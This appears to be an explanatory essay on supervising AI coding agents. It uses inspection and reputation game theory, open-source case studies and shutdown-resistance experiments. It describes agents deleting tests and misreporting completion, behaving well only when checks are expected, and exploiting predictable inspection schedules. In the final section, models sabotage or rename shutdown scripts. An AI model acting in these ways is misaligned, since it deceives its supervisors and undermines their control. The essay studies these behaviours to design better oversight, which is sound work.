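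Open-source maintainers describe the same loss. Neil (2026) points out in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV* that recruiters treat accepted contributions as a sign of skill, and that a person can now have a model find projects, find faults in them and submit the fixes. Lamb (2026) complains in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* of pull requests with long descriptions and many tests but little about the problem they solve. Some contributors submitted more than ten in a day, so his project, Apache DataFusion, limited how many each person can have open. He now plans to give priority to people who use the software.

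Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026) reports that 234 contributors and maintainers surveyed by the Linux Foundation estimated that about one in four pull requests is low quality or AI-generated. Because the question combines the two categories, the estimate can't show how much AI-generated work is bad.

### curl's bug reports

The curl project, which maintains a widely used data-transfer program, has better figures because its team checks every security report. It began paying rewards for confirmed vulnerabilities in 2019. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that more than 15% of reports used to be genuine, but fewer than 5% were in 2025. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026.

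People had suggested that curl charge a small fee for each report. A deposit that curl returns for genuine reports would be a signal in Spence's sense. With a $10 deposit and curl's lowest reward of $500, a reporter who thinks they have a 1% chance of being right expects to win $5 and lose $9.90, so they don't report. One who thinks they have a 15% chance expects to win $75 and lose $8.50, so they do. But the deposit would not stop people who wrongly believe what a chatbot told them. Stenberg rejected a fee because it would add administrative work and put off some people with genuine findings.

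By April, the problem had largely disappeared. Stenberg reports in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that the share of genuine vulnerabilities was back to 15% or 16%, even though reports arrived at about twice the 2025 rate and almost all of them involved AI. Ending the rewards may have helped, but his early figures from February suggested it made little difference, so better models are a plausible explanation. Polished writing still doesn't separate good reports from bad ones, because nearly every report has it. In a pooling outcome like this, the reader is left with the overall share of good reports, which had roughly tripled.

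### Disclosure

Asking people to declare their use of AI can restore some of the lost information. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) finds that 137 of 281 AI policies in popular open-source projects (48.8%) require this, and most of the rest give no guidance. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) finds a similar share, 60 of 118, and says disclosure is meant to help reviewers verify the work. The Linux kernel's formal rules have allowed AI-assisted code since April 2026 if the use of AI is disclosed and a person is responsible for any bugs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Reddit’s r/opensource bans AI-made and AI-focused projects, also bans non-English speakers*.

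Some evidence suggests that readers use this information. *Labor market signals* (2026) finds that recruiters who learn of language-model use place more value on good letters that people wrote themselves. But that requires reliable information about who used a model, and a false declaration is easy to make. Brockmeier (2026) recounts in *Open source security in spite of AI* that when curl added a form asking about AI use, reporters answered honestly for three or four reports and then stopped admitting to it. In the Linux Foundation survey, about one in five contributors said they never disclose AI use, and people who conceal it from maintainers may conceal it from surveys too.

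Stricter rules also depend on honesty. Linuxiac's *COSMIC Stops Accepting LLM-Generated Content in Pull Requests* reports that COSMIC, a Linux desktop environment, replaced its disclosure rule with a ban on AI-generated code, comments and descriptions. Contributors must confirm that they comply. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study in which 74% of policies required human involvement, which is also hard to check from a finished pull request.

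A supervisor who already knows that an agent wrote the code needs to know what the agent checked. Disclosure can work better here, because the harness can easily attach a log of the last test run. If agents choose what to show, one whose whole suite passed has good reason to attach its log. The supervisor can then infer that an agent without a log did worse, which gives the agent with the next-best results a reason to attach its log too, and so on until only those with the worst results leave it out. Economists call this unravelling. It assumes that agents care about the supervisor's opinion and that nobody can forge the log. An agent may also leave the log out merely because nothing prompted it to attach one, so it is safer to have the harness attach it every time.

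### Evidence that a supervisor can check

Work that takes little effort to produce can be manageable if it also takes little effort to check. Bug reports overwhelmed curl in 2025, but its pull requests were not a problem, which Stenberg credits to about 200 automated jobs that test each one before a person spends time on it. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because curl paid rewards for bug reports but not for pull requests. Still, the difference is what one would expect, since a person had to disprove each false report by hand.

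The evidence an agent can offer, from easiest to hardest to fake, is roughly:

| Evidence | How an agent with faulty code could still supply it | What a supervisor can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Write a high number | Whether the numbers match results over many tasks |
| Pull-request description | Write plausible text | Whether the text matches the diff, but not the reasons it gives |
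| Completion report | Claim checks that it never ran | Each factual claim, against the trajectory |
| Tests the agent wrote | Test only cases that the faulty code handles | Whether the tests fail on the old code and pass on the new |
| Reproducible demonstration | Build it around inputs that happen to work | The result, on a clean machine with different inputs |
| Machine-checked proof | Prove something weaker than the task requires | The proof, with a checker, and the specification, by reading it |

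An agent's stated confidence is the easiest of its statements to fake, because no single failure refutes an estimate of 80%. A completion report is somewhat harder to fake because it can be checked against the harness's own record. Most reports are probably fair, since Transluce's judge found severe overselling in under 2% of sessions in both of its datasets, but a supervisor can't tell which ones are false without checking.

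Tests that an agent writes for its own fix can look more convincing than they are. Suppose the agent special-cases one invoice dated 29 February and adds three tests for that invoice. All three fail on the old code and pass on the new code, as tests for a real repair would. Running them on the old code catches tests that pass whatever the program does, but not tests that are too narrow. To catch those, the supervisor can change the amount on the invoice and see whether the new code still gives the right result, or break the date calculation on purpose and see whether any test fails.

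A demonstration is hard to fake only if the supervisor runs it, because pasted output is just another description. In May 2025, the curl project received a report of a security flaw that included a proof of concept, set-up instructions and output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program. The debugging session was fake, and the function named in the report did not exist.

Demonstrations are also better at proving that a bug exists than that it is gone. One wrong total proves the fault, but a hundred correct totals leave other dates untested. A proof can cover every date, but it shows only that the code meets its specification, which may be wrong. If the specification defines the daily charge as the annual fee divided by 365, an agent can prove that its code meets it even though the code charges customers too much in a leap year. The supervisor should therefore write the specification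 or at least read it, which is often much quicker than reading the code. Few business programs have a specification precise enough for a proof, so for most changes the best evidence will be a demonstration that the supervisor can rerun with new inputs.

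## How checks and a shared future change behaviour

Rerunning a demonstration takes time, so most supervisors will check only some of an agent's tasks. An agent that knows this may still work more carefully on all of them. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the theory of such checks, which grew out of arms-control problems in the 1960s and now extends to auditing and environmental surveillance. The theory starts from a statistical test for violations and adds an opponent who chooses whether to commit one and can manipulate the data to hide it.

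### How often to check

Suppose an agent gains 1 by cutting a corner on a task, for example by special-casing the leap-day invoice. The supervisor checks a share c of tasks at random, and a check detects a cut corner 80% of the time. An agent that the supervisor catches loses the gain and pays a penalty of 4. On average, cutting a corner is therefore worth

(1 − 0.8c) × 1 − 0.8c × 4 = 1 − 4c

Careful work is worth 0 on the same scale. The agent does best to cut every corner if the supervisor checks fewer than 25% of tasks, and to cut none if the supervisor checks more than 25%. At exactly 25%, it is indifferent.

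The supervisor can use a similar calculation to decide whether to check a task. Suppose a check costs $1 and catches 80% of cut corners, and an undetected cut corner costs $50. If the agent cuts corners on a share x of its tasks, a check saves 0.8 × $50 × x = $40x on average, so it is worth making only if x is above 1/40, or 2.5%.

If the agent always cut corners, the supervisor would check every task. The agent would then stop cutting corners, the supervisor would stop checking, and the agent would start again. The only stable outcome is a mixed equilibrium, in which each side acts at random, at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between its two options. Here the supervisor checks 25% of tasks and the agent cuts corners on 2.5%.

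Each side's rate depends on what the other side stands to gain or lose, which has some odd consequences:

| Change to the example | Tasks checked | Tasks with a cut corner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 2.5% |
| Penalty of 9 instead of 4 | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| A check costs 0.5 instead of 1 | 25% | 1.25% |
| Checks detect 40% instead of 80% | 50% | 5% |

A harsher penalty saves the supervisor work but doesn't make the agent more careful, because the supervisor responds by checking less. If a check catches a cut corner less than 20% of the time, checking every task still won't deter this agent.

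A careless agent, whose lapses don't depend on the checks, requires a different policy. The supervisor should check all its tasks if it lapses on more than 2.5% of them, and otherwise check only enough to keep its estimate of the lapse rate current. Checking at random to deter lapses makes sense only if the agent responds to checks.

### Announcing the rate

In the mixed equilibrium, the supervisor loses an average of 1.25 per task. It can lose much less by announcing that it will check 26% of tasks and then doing so. Cutting a corner then loses the agent 0.04 on average, so an agent that decides by average payoff never does it, and the supervisor loses only 0.26 per task, all of it from checking.

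Game theorists call this inspector leadership. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) concludes that, under reasonable assumptions, announced procedures lead to legal behaviour even if the inspector sometimes raises false alarms. This result also fits everyday experience better than models in which someone always violates the rules. The book chapter *Inspector Leadership* observes that the vast majority of people under inspection obey them.

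The announced rate is hard to keep to because, once the agent complies, every check lowers the supervisor's payoff by 1 and finds nothing. The supervisor is then tempted to stop checking, and an agent that expects this has no reason to comply. A supervisor can reduce the temptation by having the harness select tasks at random and hold each selected task until someone has reviewed it.

A margin of one percentage point is also too small. If the agent thinks checks detect only 75% of cut corners, cutting one still looks slightly profitable when 26% of tasks are checked. Checking 30% would deter this agent too, and costs only 0.04 more per task.

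The agent must also be unable to predict which tasks the supervisor will check. If a team reviews only the largest 30% of pull requests, the smaller ones go unchecked, and an agent can easily tell how large its own change is. The team can avoid this problem by selecting pull requests at random within each size range.

### False alarms and checks that run out

False alarms weaken deterrence because they penalize careful work too. If a check wrongly flags 5% of careful tasks and the supervisor applies the penalty of 4 to every flag, the agent loses an average of 0.2c per careful task, where c is the checking rate. The agent is indifferent between careful and careless work when 1 − 4c = −0.2c, or c = 26.3%, so the announced 26% would no longer be enough. With a false-positive rate of 20%, the supervisor would have to check more than 31% of tasks.

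If the announcement deters every violation, every flag is a false alarm, but the supervisor must keep acting on flags to preserve the deterrent. The best remedy is to examine flagged work more closely before imposing a penalty. If that examination always clears careful work and confirms real violations, the required rate falls back to 25%.

*Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time* (Rothenstein and Zamir, 2002) shows how a false alarm can also reveal information to the person being inspected. In its model, a factory manager chooses when to start polluting, and an inspector has one surprise inspection before a perfect one at the end of the period. The manager doesn't notice the surprise inspection unless it raises an alarm. If the alarm is false, the manager learns that there will be no more surprise inspections and starts polluting at once.

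If inspections have a false-positive rate of 5% and a detection rate of 80%, then under their formulas the inspector should check at a random moment in the first 56% of the period. Pollution then goes undetected for 45% of the period on average, compared with 37% if inspections were error-free.

A supervisor with a fixed number of checks has the same problem on a larger scale. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) studies an inspector who spreads a limited number of inspections over a set number of periods while the opponent keeps count. Suppose a supervisor has two checks for ten tasks, a check always detects a violation, and the penalty is four times the gain. By von Stengel's formulas, the supervisor should check the first task with a probability of about 13% and adjust the probability after each task. If the supervisor commits to this schedule, the agent behaves well as long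 as a check remains. After the second check, it can commit violations undetected. On average, 1.2 of the ten tasks are left unprotected in this way.

A supervisor can close this gap by deciding separately whether to check each task, with the same probability every time, because the agent then can't work out how many checks are left. This makes the supervisor's workload less predictable. With a 30% chance of a check on each of 200 tasks, the supervisor would usually have to check between 47 and 73.

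### When future trust outweighs a present gain

So far the penalty has been a fixed number. In a continuing relationship, the supervisor can instead stop delegating to an agent it catches, so the penalty is the loss of all future work.

Let g be the gain from cutting a corner now, d the chance that the supervisor catches it, and v the value to the agent of each future task. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight the agent gives to the next task compared with the present one. It is lower if the agent is impatient or if there may be no next task. All future tasks together are worth v(δ + δ² + δ³ + …), which equals vδ/(1 − δ). The agent does best to work carefully if

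g ≤ d × v × δ/(1 − δ)

Suppose g is 1, v is 0.5 and δ is 0.95. If the supervisor checks 25% of tasks and detects 80% of cut corners, d is 0.2, and the right-hand side is 0.2 × 0.5 × 19 = 1.9. The expected future loss exceeds the gain of 1, so the agent works carefully. If δ falls to 0.9, the right-hand side falls to 0.9 and the agent cuts the corner.

The prospect of future work gives an agent no reason to be careful on a task it knows is the last. It may also be too weak a reason on an unusually valuable task. If an agent that has handled invoices carefully for years is given access to the payment system, and cutting a corner there would gain it more than it would lose in future work, it has reason to cut the corner. Its record on invoices is then poor evidence of how it will act with the payment system, because the gains from cutting corners on invoices never exceeded the value of future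 trust.

If both sides know which task is last, trust can break down on the earlier tasks too. A supervisor who expects the agent to cut corners on task 50, the last one, won't delegate it on trust. The agent then has no future trust to lose by cutting corners on task 49, so it cuts them there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier task. Leaving the end date open prevents this.

### How a reputation can form

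The argument about the last task seems too strong, since people often behave well in relationships that have a known end. The economist Reinhard Selten described this puzzle in 1978 as the chain-store paradox. A monopolist with shops in many towns faces a possible competitor in each, one town after another. A price war in the last town would cost the monopolist more than it gained, so the competitor there enters, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier town, back to the first. Yet one would expect a monopolist to fight the early competitors to deter the rest.

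Schmidt (1992), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Characterization in Repeated Games with Conflicting Interests*, recounts how economists resolved it. In 1982, Kreps and Wilson and, separately, Milgrom and Roberts showed that if competitors think there is a small chance that the monopolist prefers price wars, an ordinary monopolist has good reason to imitate one that does. In the same year, all four showed that a similar doubt can sustain cooperation in a game with a fixed number of rounds.

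These results depended on which unusual type people had in mind, and in 1986 Fudenberg and Maskin showed that a theorist can justify almost any outcome by picking a suitable type. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) gives a more robust result. If there is some chance that a long-lived player is committed to the behaviour it would most like to promise, then in every equilibrium a patient player of the ordinary type earns nearly as much as if it could make that promise.

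The proof relies on a limit to how often a supervisor can be surprised. Suppose a supervisor thinks there is a 1% chance that a new agent is a type that always works carefully. For each task, the supervisor decides in advance whether to merge the work on trust or do a full review, and chooses the review unless it thinks careful work is at least 90% likely. Everyone learns afterwards whether the work was careful.

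An ordinary agent can imitate the careful type. Whenever the supervisor thinks careful work is less than 90% likely and then sees it, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of the always-careful type by more than 1/0.9. That probability starts at 0.01 and can't exceed 1, so the number k of such surprises has to satisfy

0.01 × (1/0.9)ᵏ ≤ 1, or k ≤ ln 0.01 / ln 0.9 ≈ 43.7

The supervisor therefore does at most 43 full reviews, although these needn't be of the first 43 tasks. If a trusted task is worth 1 to the agent and a reviewed one 0, an agent with δ = 0.99 is guaranteed at least 65% of the value it would get if the supervisor trusted it from the start. With δ = 0.999, the guarantee rises to 96%.

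The bound assumes a supervisor who cares only about the current task. A patient one might keep reviewing to learn more about the agent, even when a review isn't worthwhile for the current task. Schmidt extends the result to patient opponents only in games of "conflicting interests", where the behaviour the first player would like to promise leaves the other player with the worst outcome it can be forced to accept. Delegation isn't such a game, because a supervisor benefits from careful work.

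The agent also needs a chance to show how reliable it is. Levine and Fudenberg note that the result needs changing if the players don't move simultaneously, because different strategies may then look the same. For example, a supervisor who gives an agent no work can't learn how carefully the agent would have done it.

Building a reputation may also not be worthwhile. Pei (2023), in *Reputation Effects Under Interdependent Values*, finds that if the committed type is rare enough, the return to building a reputation can be so low that a player does strictly better by abandoning it. The result covers games in which the informed player knows something that also affects the other side's payoff. A coding agent that has read more of the code than its supervisor could easily be in this position.

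### Why a reputation may wear out

In the example above, everyone learned after each task whether the work had been careful. With coding agents, supervisors usually have only noisy evidence, such as test results. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, show that this makes a large difference in the long run. Their simplest example fits delegation well, with the agent's payoff given first:

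| | Supervisor trusts | Supervisor reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agent works carefully | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Agent cuts corners | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the agent and supervisor interact only once, the agent gains by cutting corners whatever the supervisor does, so the supervisor reviews the work and each gets a payoff of 1. The agent can't credibly promise to work carefully, because it would gain by breaking the promise.

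Suppose the tests pass after 90% of careful work and 50% of careless work. If the supervisor knows that the agent is an ordinary one, even a very patient agent can get an average payoff of at most 1.75 per task. If the supervisor thinks there is a small chance that the agent is the always-careful type, a very patient ordinary agent can average nearly 2. But Cripps and colleagues prove that this benefit is temporary, because in any equilibrium the supervisor eventually becomes practically certain that an ordinary agent is ordinary.

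The reason is clearest in equilibria where behaviour depends only on current reputation. If observers expected an ordinary agent to work carefully on every task, its test results would look the same as those of the always-careful type. A failed test would not be evidence about its type and would not reduce trust in it, so the agent would have no reason to be careful. It must therefore sometimes work carelessly, and its results gradually reveal its type.

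Suppose an agent cuts corners on 5% of tasks. Its tests then fail 12% of the time instead of 10%. If the supervisor is 90% sure that the agent always works carefully, one failure lowers this only to 88%, so each lapse does little harm to the agent's reputation. But after about 1,100 tasks, the odds that it always works carefully will typically have fallen tenfold. If it cuts corners on only 1% of tasks, the same drop takes about 26,000 tasks.

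The theorem doesn't establish how quickly a reputation disappears, because the speed depends on how often the agent lapses, which varies between equilibria. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships*, prove that for any given game there is a date by which the reputation has very probably gone in every equilibrium. Their proof is by contradiction and doesn't identify the date, which could be long after any coding agent has gone out of use.

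This also explains why the theorem doesn't contradict Levine and Fudenberg's result. Their result keeps the supervisor's initial doubt fixed and concerns increasingly patient agents, for whom the early period of good behaviour accounts for nearly all of the overall payoff. The theorem concerns an agent with a fixed level of patience, whose reputation eventually disappears.

The theorem concerns only an agent that imitates a reliable one, so a truly reliable agent can keep its reputation. An agent can also keep its reputation if careful work is in its interest anyway, for example because random checks remove any gain from cutting corners.

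Perfect monitoring can make even an imitator's reputation permanent, because a single lapse would expose the imitator. Cripps and colleagues point out that this fails if the committed type, which the imitator copies, itself acts partly at random. The reliable agent in the earlier examples sometimes makes mistakes, so an imitator could pass off a lapse as one of them even if the log were complete.

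Reputation can keep influencing an agent's behaviour if the supervisor's doubt about the agent's type is continually renewed, as it may be when new model versions are released. This doubt makes it harder for the supervisor to become certain that the agent is good or that it is bad.

### What an AI agent has to lose

All these models assume that the agent dislikes the penalty. For a coding agent, there are several candidates:

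| Possible penalty | When it falls | What bears it |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor rejects the work and asks for another attempt | In the same session | The running agent |
| The supervisor withdraws permissions | In later sessions | The account or configuration |
| The developer retrains the model | In a later version | The model's successor |
| Customers leave | Over months | The developer |

Rejecting the agent's work is the most promising penalty for the inspection game, because it happens within the session. A model trained to complete tasks might act as if it had something to lose when a supervisor rejects its work, but this is conjecture. It could also respond by getting better at hiding any shortcuts it takes.

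Liu (2026), in *Blackwell Boundaries*, models the withdrawal of permissions. An agent chooses between following a protocol and a profitable deviation, and after each block of n tasks the supervisor uses noisy audit signals to decide whether to restrict its access. If a deviation gains g and a restriction costs the agent L, Liu's condition for good behaviour is roughly

g ≤ δⁿ × P(restriction after deviating) × L

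This leaves out the chance that the supervisor restricts an honest agent. What deters the agent is the difference between the two probabilities, since it can't avoid the restrictions that follow honest work. The rule in Liu's example is to restrict access after any suspicious signal. Liu's worked probabilities don't appear to match the paper's own signal distribution, so here is the same rule with suspect events in 20% of a careless agent's tasks and 2% of a reliable agent's:

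| Tasks in a block | Careless agent restricted | Reliable agent restricted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 10% | 58 points |
| 12 | 93% | 22% | 72 points |
| 20 | 99% | 33% | 66 points |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 87% | 13 points |

Under this rule, more evidence eventually weakens the incentive, because almost every agent will have a suspect event sooner or later. A supervisor with long blocks should set a higher threshold.

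The rule can also backfire. In Liu's example, an honest agent produces the suspicious signal half the time, while one of the two kinds of deviating agent produces it only 27% of the time. Restricting access after that signal would punish honest agents more often than deviating agents of this kind. The paper's main result compares two monitors that Liu constructs. The first does better on a whole set of standard statistical measures, but the second leads to better decisions about when to restrict an agent. The paper is pure theory, so it gives no evidence that any agent responds to such incentives.

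#### Memory and a stake in the future

Whether an agent has a future to protect depends on what it values, not on whether it remembers earlier sessions. An agent with no memory of them might still behave well to protect later copies of itself if its goals extend beyond the current session. Self-preservation would be such a goal, but it is far from established that ordinary coding agents have it. If an agent doesn't care about later sessions, its δ between sessions is zero, so the prospect of losing future work can't deter it even if it remembers everything.

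In a long session, the work still to come can give an agent a reason not to cut corners. If an agent has fifty fixes to make and the supervisor ends the session after catching a cut corner, the agent could lose the remaining work. That reason is gone by the last fix, as with any last task, because there is no later work to lose.

The 2004 version of the theorem about fading reputations also depends on memory, because the agent can't see what the supervisor believes and has to infer it from a long history of its own observations. An agent that starts each session afresh can't do this unless its notes record how earlier supervisors treated it. The theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to a series of separate sessions, although an agent may still lose its reputation by making mistakes.

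#### Training in place of penalties

Training can have a similar effect even if the agent has no foresight. Suppose a developer scores a cut corner at +1 if the grader misses it and −4 if the grader catches it, while careful work scores 0. Training makes behaviour with a higher average score more common. If graders check 30% of training tasks and detect 80% of the cut corners in those tasks, cutting corners scores −0.2 on average, so training discourages it. If they check only 10%, it scores +0.6, and training teaches the model to cut corners.

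This is the inspection game again, but the checking rate that matters is the one in training. A supervisor who later checks 30% of real tasks doesn't change the model's parameters unless the developer uses the results for further training. A higher rate in deployment can therefore deter the agent only if the model has learned to respond to what it is told about checks. If the model could recognise graders' checks in training, it may instead have learned to be careful only when it sees signs of a check, which is a problem of evaluation awareness.

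#### Who bears the reputation

The developer comes closest to the long-lived player in the theorems. It has revenue to protect, remembers past incidents and deals with thousands of supervisors who can share what they observe. But it chooses only how to train the model and which version to sell, not each action the model takes. The developer's reputation gives it more reason to remove faults that customers notice than faults they don't.

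Supervisors can use a model version's reputation as evidence of its reliability, since many sessions share the same weights. But they shouldn't count on the agent trying to protect that reputation, because it may have no interest in doing so.

An account is the weakest thing to attach a reputation to, because its owner can often replace it. The reputation formula in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) is a version of the smoothed success rate in which older jobs count for less and newcomers start at the community average. In one set of simulations, each job lost 15% of its weight whenever a new one arrived. With those settings and a community average of 0.6, three jobs of quality 0.2 would lower an agent's score to 0.31. If its owner could open a new account, the score would return to 0.6 at once. Even without a new account, a bad job would keep only a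 fifth of its original weight after ten more jobs.

### Experiments with competing agents

Chiu and colleagues built this formula into AI-Work, a simulated marketplace where language models bid for small jobs. In each round, an agent either bids or gives up income to train a skill. Buyers choose mainly on price and a public reputation score based on the quality of the agent's past work. Eight models from 2025 and two simple fixed strategies competed for 100 rounds, and the researchers averaged the results over ten runs.

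Most of the models earned more than the fixed strategies, so they evidently adapted to the market to some degree. But a good reputation was no guarantee of success:

| Agent | Share of the market | Average reputation (out of 5) | Average winning bid, as a share of the budget | Rounds spent training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.0% | 3.34 | 55% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 2.80 | 74% | 1.9% |
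| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | 3.36 | 73% | 13.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.7% | 2.68 | 86% | 0.0% |

GPT-5 won a larger share than Gemini despite having one of the lowest reputations. Gemini gave up income in 13% of its rounds to train, and it seems to have lost more income this way than it gained from its reputation.

The rules of the market changed how much the agents invested in quality. They trained less when the platform revealed the previous round's winning prices, because they competed more on price. They trained more when they were paid according to the quality of each job instead of a flat fee. Under the flat fee, quality could affect income only through reputation and later jobs. Paying for quality would also encourage agents that already cared about their reputation, so the comparison doesn't isolate how much reputation mattered.

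Agents whose prompts told them to assess their own skills, consider their rivals and plan ahead won about 1.5 times the market share of agents with standard prompts. Any concern these models showed for the future may therefore have come largely from their instructions.

The experiments can't show whether reputation deters shirking. In the main experiments, a formula generated the quality of each job from the agent's skill, so no agent could choose to do a job badly. They test how a market works with hidden types (here, skill), while the inspection game is about hidden actions, such as shirking.

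A supervisor could test deterrence on a coding agent more directly. For each task, the harness would choose at random whether to tell the agent that bad work has a 5% or a 50% chance of being rejected after a check. To keep both statements true, the supervisor would review every task for the experiment but reject bad work only at the announced rate. Detecting a fall from 4% to 2% in the share of tasks where the agent cuts corners would take about 1,100 tasks under each announcement. If the agent cut corners equally often under both, the supervisor would have little reason to count on deterrence and should value checks for the faults they catch.

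## Telling inability, misunderstanding and intent apart

When a supervisor catches an agent taking a shortcut, the record may not show why the agent took it. A behavioural type leaves out motive, which a supervisor can often ignore when only predicting the agent's behaviour on the next fifty similar tasks. Motive becomes important when something changes, such as the instructions or the model. Clearer instructions will help a confused agent but probably not a deceptive one, and a more capable version of a deceptive agent may hide its shortcuts better.

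### One deleted test

Suppose a supervisor asks an agent to fix the leap-day invoice and tidy up the tests. The agent edits the date calculation twice, but the invoice total is still wrong. It then deletes the file that contains the leap-day test, runs the remaining tests and reports that all tests pass.

The agent may have deleted the test by mistake, for example by typing the wrong file name. It may have misread an ambiguous instruction and taken "tidy up" to include removing a test that looked out of date. It may have been reward hacking, deleting the test because that was the easiest way to make the suite pass. Or it may have known that the total was still wrong and deleted the test to hide this from the supervisor.

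The tool calls could be identical in all four cases, and reasoning such as "remove the old leap-day file" would also fit all four. When each explanation makes the trace equally probable, every likelihood ratio is 1, and the supervisor is left with their prior beliefs about the agent.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of inferring what someone values from what they do. Many different goals can fit the same behaviour, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, trace this observation to Ng and Russell in 2000. Some of the ambiguity is harmless, since doubling the value of every outcome doesn't change which one is best. Amin and Singh found in 2016 that an observer can resolve the rest by watching an agent in a wide enough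 range of environments, provided the agent always does what is best for its goals.

Armstrong and Mindermann drop that last condition. They describe an agent by a reward function R, which gives the value of each action, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner includes all the agent's skill, biases and mistaken beliefs. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). Here are two descriptions of the agent that deleted the test:

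R(keep) = 1, R(delete) = −1, and p picks the action with the lowest value: delete

R(keep) = −1, R(delete) = 1, and p picks the action with the highest value: delete

An agent may delete a test because it wants the test gone and acts on that, or because it wants to keep the test but always does the opposite of what it wants. Watching the agent in more situations can't show which explanation is right, because reversing both its values and the planner that turns them into actions leaves its behaviour unchanged in every situation.

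Any goal fits any behaviour, because one can always choose a planner that ignores the goal and produces the behaviour that the observer saw. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simpler explanations doesn't exclude silly ones like this. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Reversing an explanation takes only a few extra instructions, so the reversed version is about as simple as the original. An explanation in which the agent has no goals and just produces its behaviour is simpler than any sensible one. These results depend on using a "reasonable" programming language, and nobody has settled what counts as reasonable.

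People often agree about each other's motives, so, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, they must share assumptions that they didn't get from behaviour alone. A supervisor can make a similar, modest assumption about a coding agent, that its competence is roughly the same from one situation to the next. An agent that fixes difficult bugs all day is unlikely to do the opposite of what it wants whenever it meets a test. Under this assumption, the supervisor can learn about the agent's goals by observing it in varied situations, because agents with different goals should act differently in at least some of them.

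The assumption can still fail. For example, an agent may be good at date arithmetic but poor at judging which tests matter, and its mistakes would then look like indifference to tests.

### Changing the situation

To put this into practice, the supervisor writes down the rival explanations and looks for a change in the situation on which they disagree. The supervisor then reruns the task several times from the same starting commit, with and without the change, and compares how often the agent deletes the test. For the four explanations above, three changes are enough:

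| Explanation | Tell the agent to keep every test | Give the agent the correct calculation | Tell the agent that the supervisor will see a list of deleted tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Deletions continue | Deletions continue | Deletions continue |
| Ambiguous instruction | Deletions stop | Deletions continue | Deletions continue |
| Reward hacking | Deletions may continue | Deletions stop | Deletions continue |
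| Concealment | Deletions may continue | Deletions stop | Deletions stop |

A real agent's deletion rate will change rather than drop to zero. Suppose the agent deletes the test in 40% of reruns under the original instruction. Suppose also that a clear instruction would leave that rate at 40% if the error explanation is right, but cut it to 2% if the ambiguity explanation is right. Ten reruns with the clear instruction and no deletions would then favour ambiguity by about 135 to 1.

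The same ten reruns hardly distinguish ambiguity from reward hacking, because an agent that would delete a test for a better score may still obey an explicit rule. This is why the table entry is "may continue", and why the supervisor needs the other two changes. An agent can also have more than one reason, so a partial drop in the rate doesn't necessarily mean the experiment went wrong.

### Did the models want to survive?

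Researchers have used this method to study a more alarming behaviour, resistance to shutdown. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, by Palisade Research, tested models on a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut down the machine. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

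The models might have wanted to survive, or they might have treated the shutdown as an obstacle to the task that the user had set. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a 2025 attempt to find out which. The researchers built a similar environment, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had to keep requesting problems and submit all the answers at the end. They ran each version 1,000 times and counted the model as complying only if its next action after the warning was to request another problem:

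| Version | Gemini complied |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Instructions mention a possible shutdown and ask the model to allow it | 84% |
| Instructions put the shutdown ahead of every other instruction | 100% |
| As above, and the model will be wiped and replaced by a newer one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

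The 7% looks worse than it is because this definition counts a model as noncompliant even if it only saved its work or submitted its answers early before the shutdown, whereas Palisade had counted only successful sabotage. But in the second version, the remaining 16% included some attempts to rename the shutdown script or make it impossible to run.

The last row is the best evidence against a strong wish to survive. A model with such a wish should resist a shutdown after its task as much as during it. Gemini never did in 1,000 runs, so by the rule of three its true rate of non-compliance there is probably below 0.3%. The version that threatens replacement is weaker evidence, because its instructions also told the model clearly what to do. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied every time in the last three versions too, over 500 runs each.

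In a follow-up, Palisade found that clearer instructions reduced resistance but did not eliminate it. Google DeepMind's researchers tried Palisade's new wording in their environment and confirmed that it worked less well than theirs. The 100% figure therefore depends on particular wording. Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models and finds that models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it appeared in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, than in the user's message. This is hard to explain by unclear priorities alone, since developers usually want the system prompt to take precedence.

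One of Palisade's researchers later replied that the two teams largely agree. On this account, the resistance comes mostly from something like a drive to complete tasks rather than a general motive to survive.

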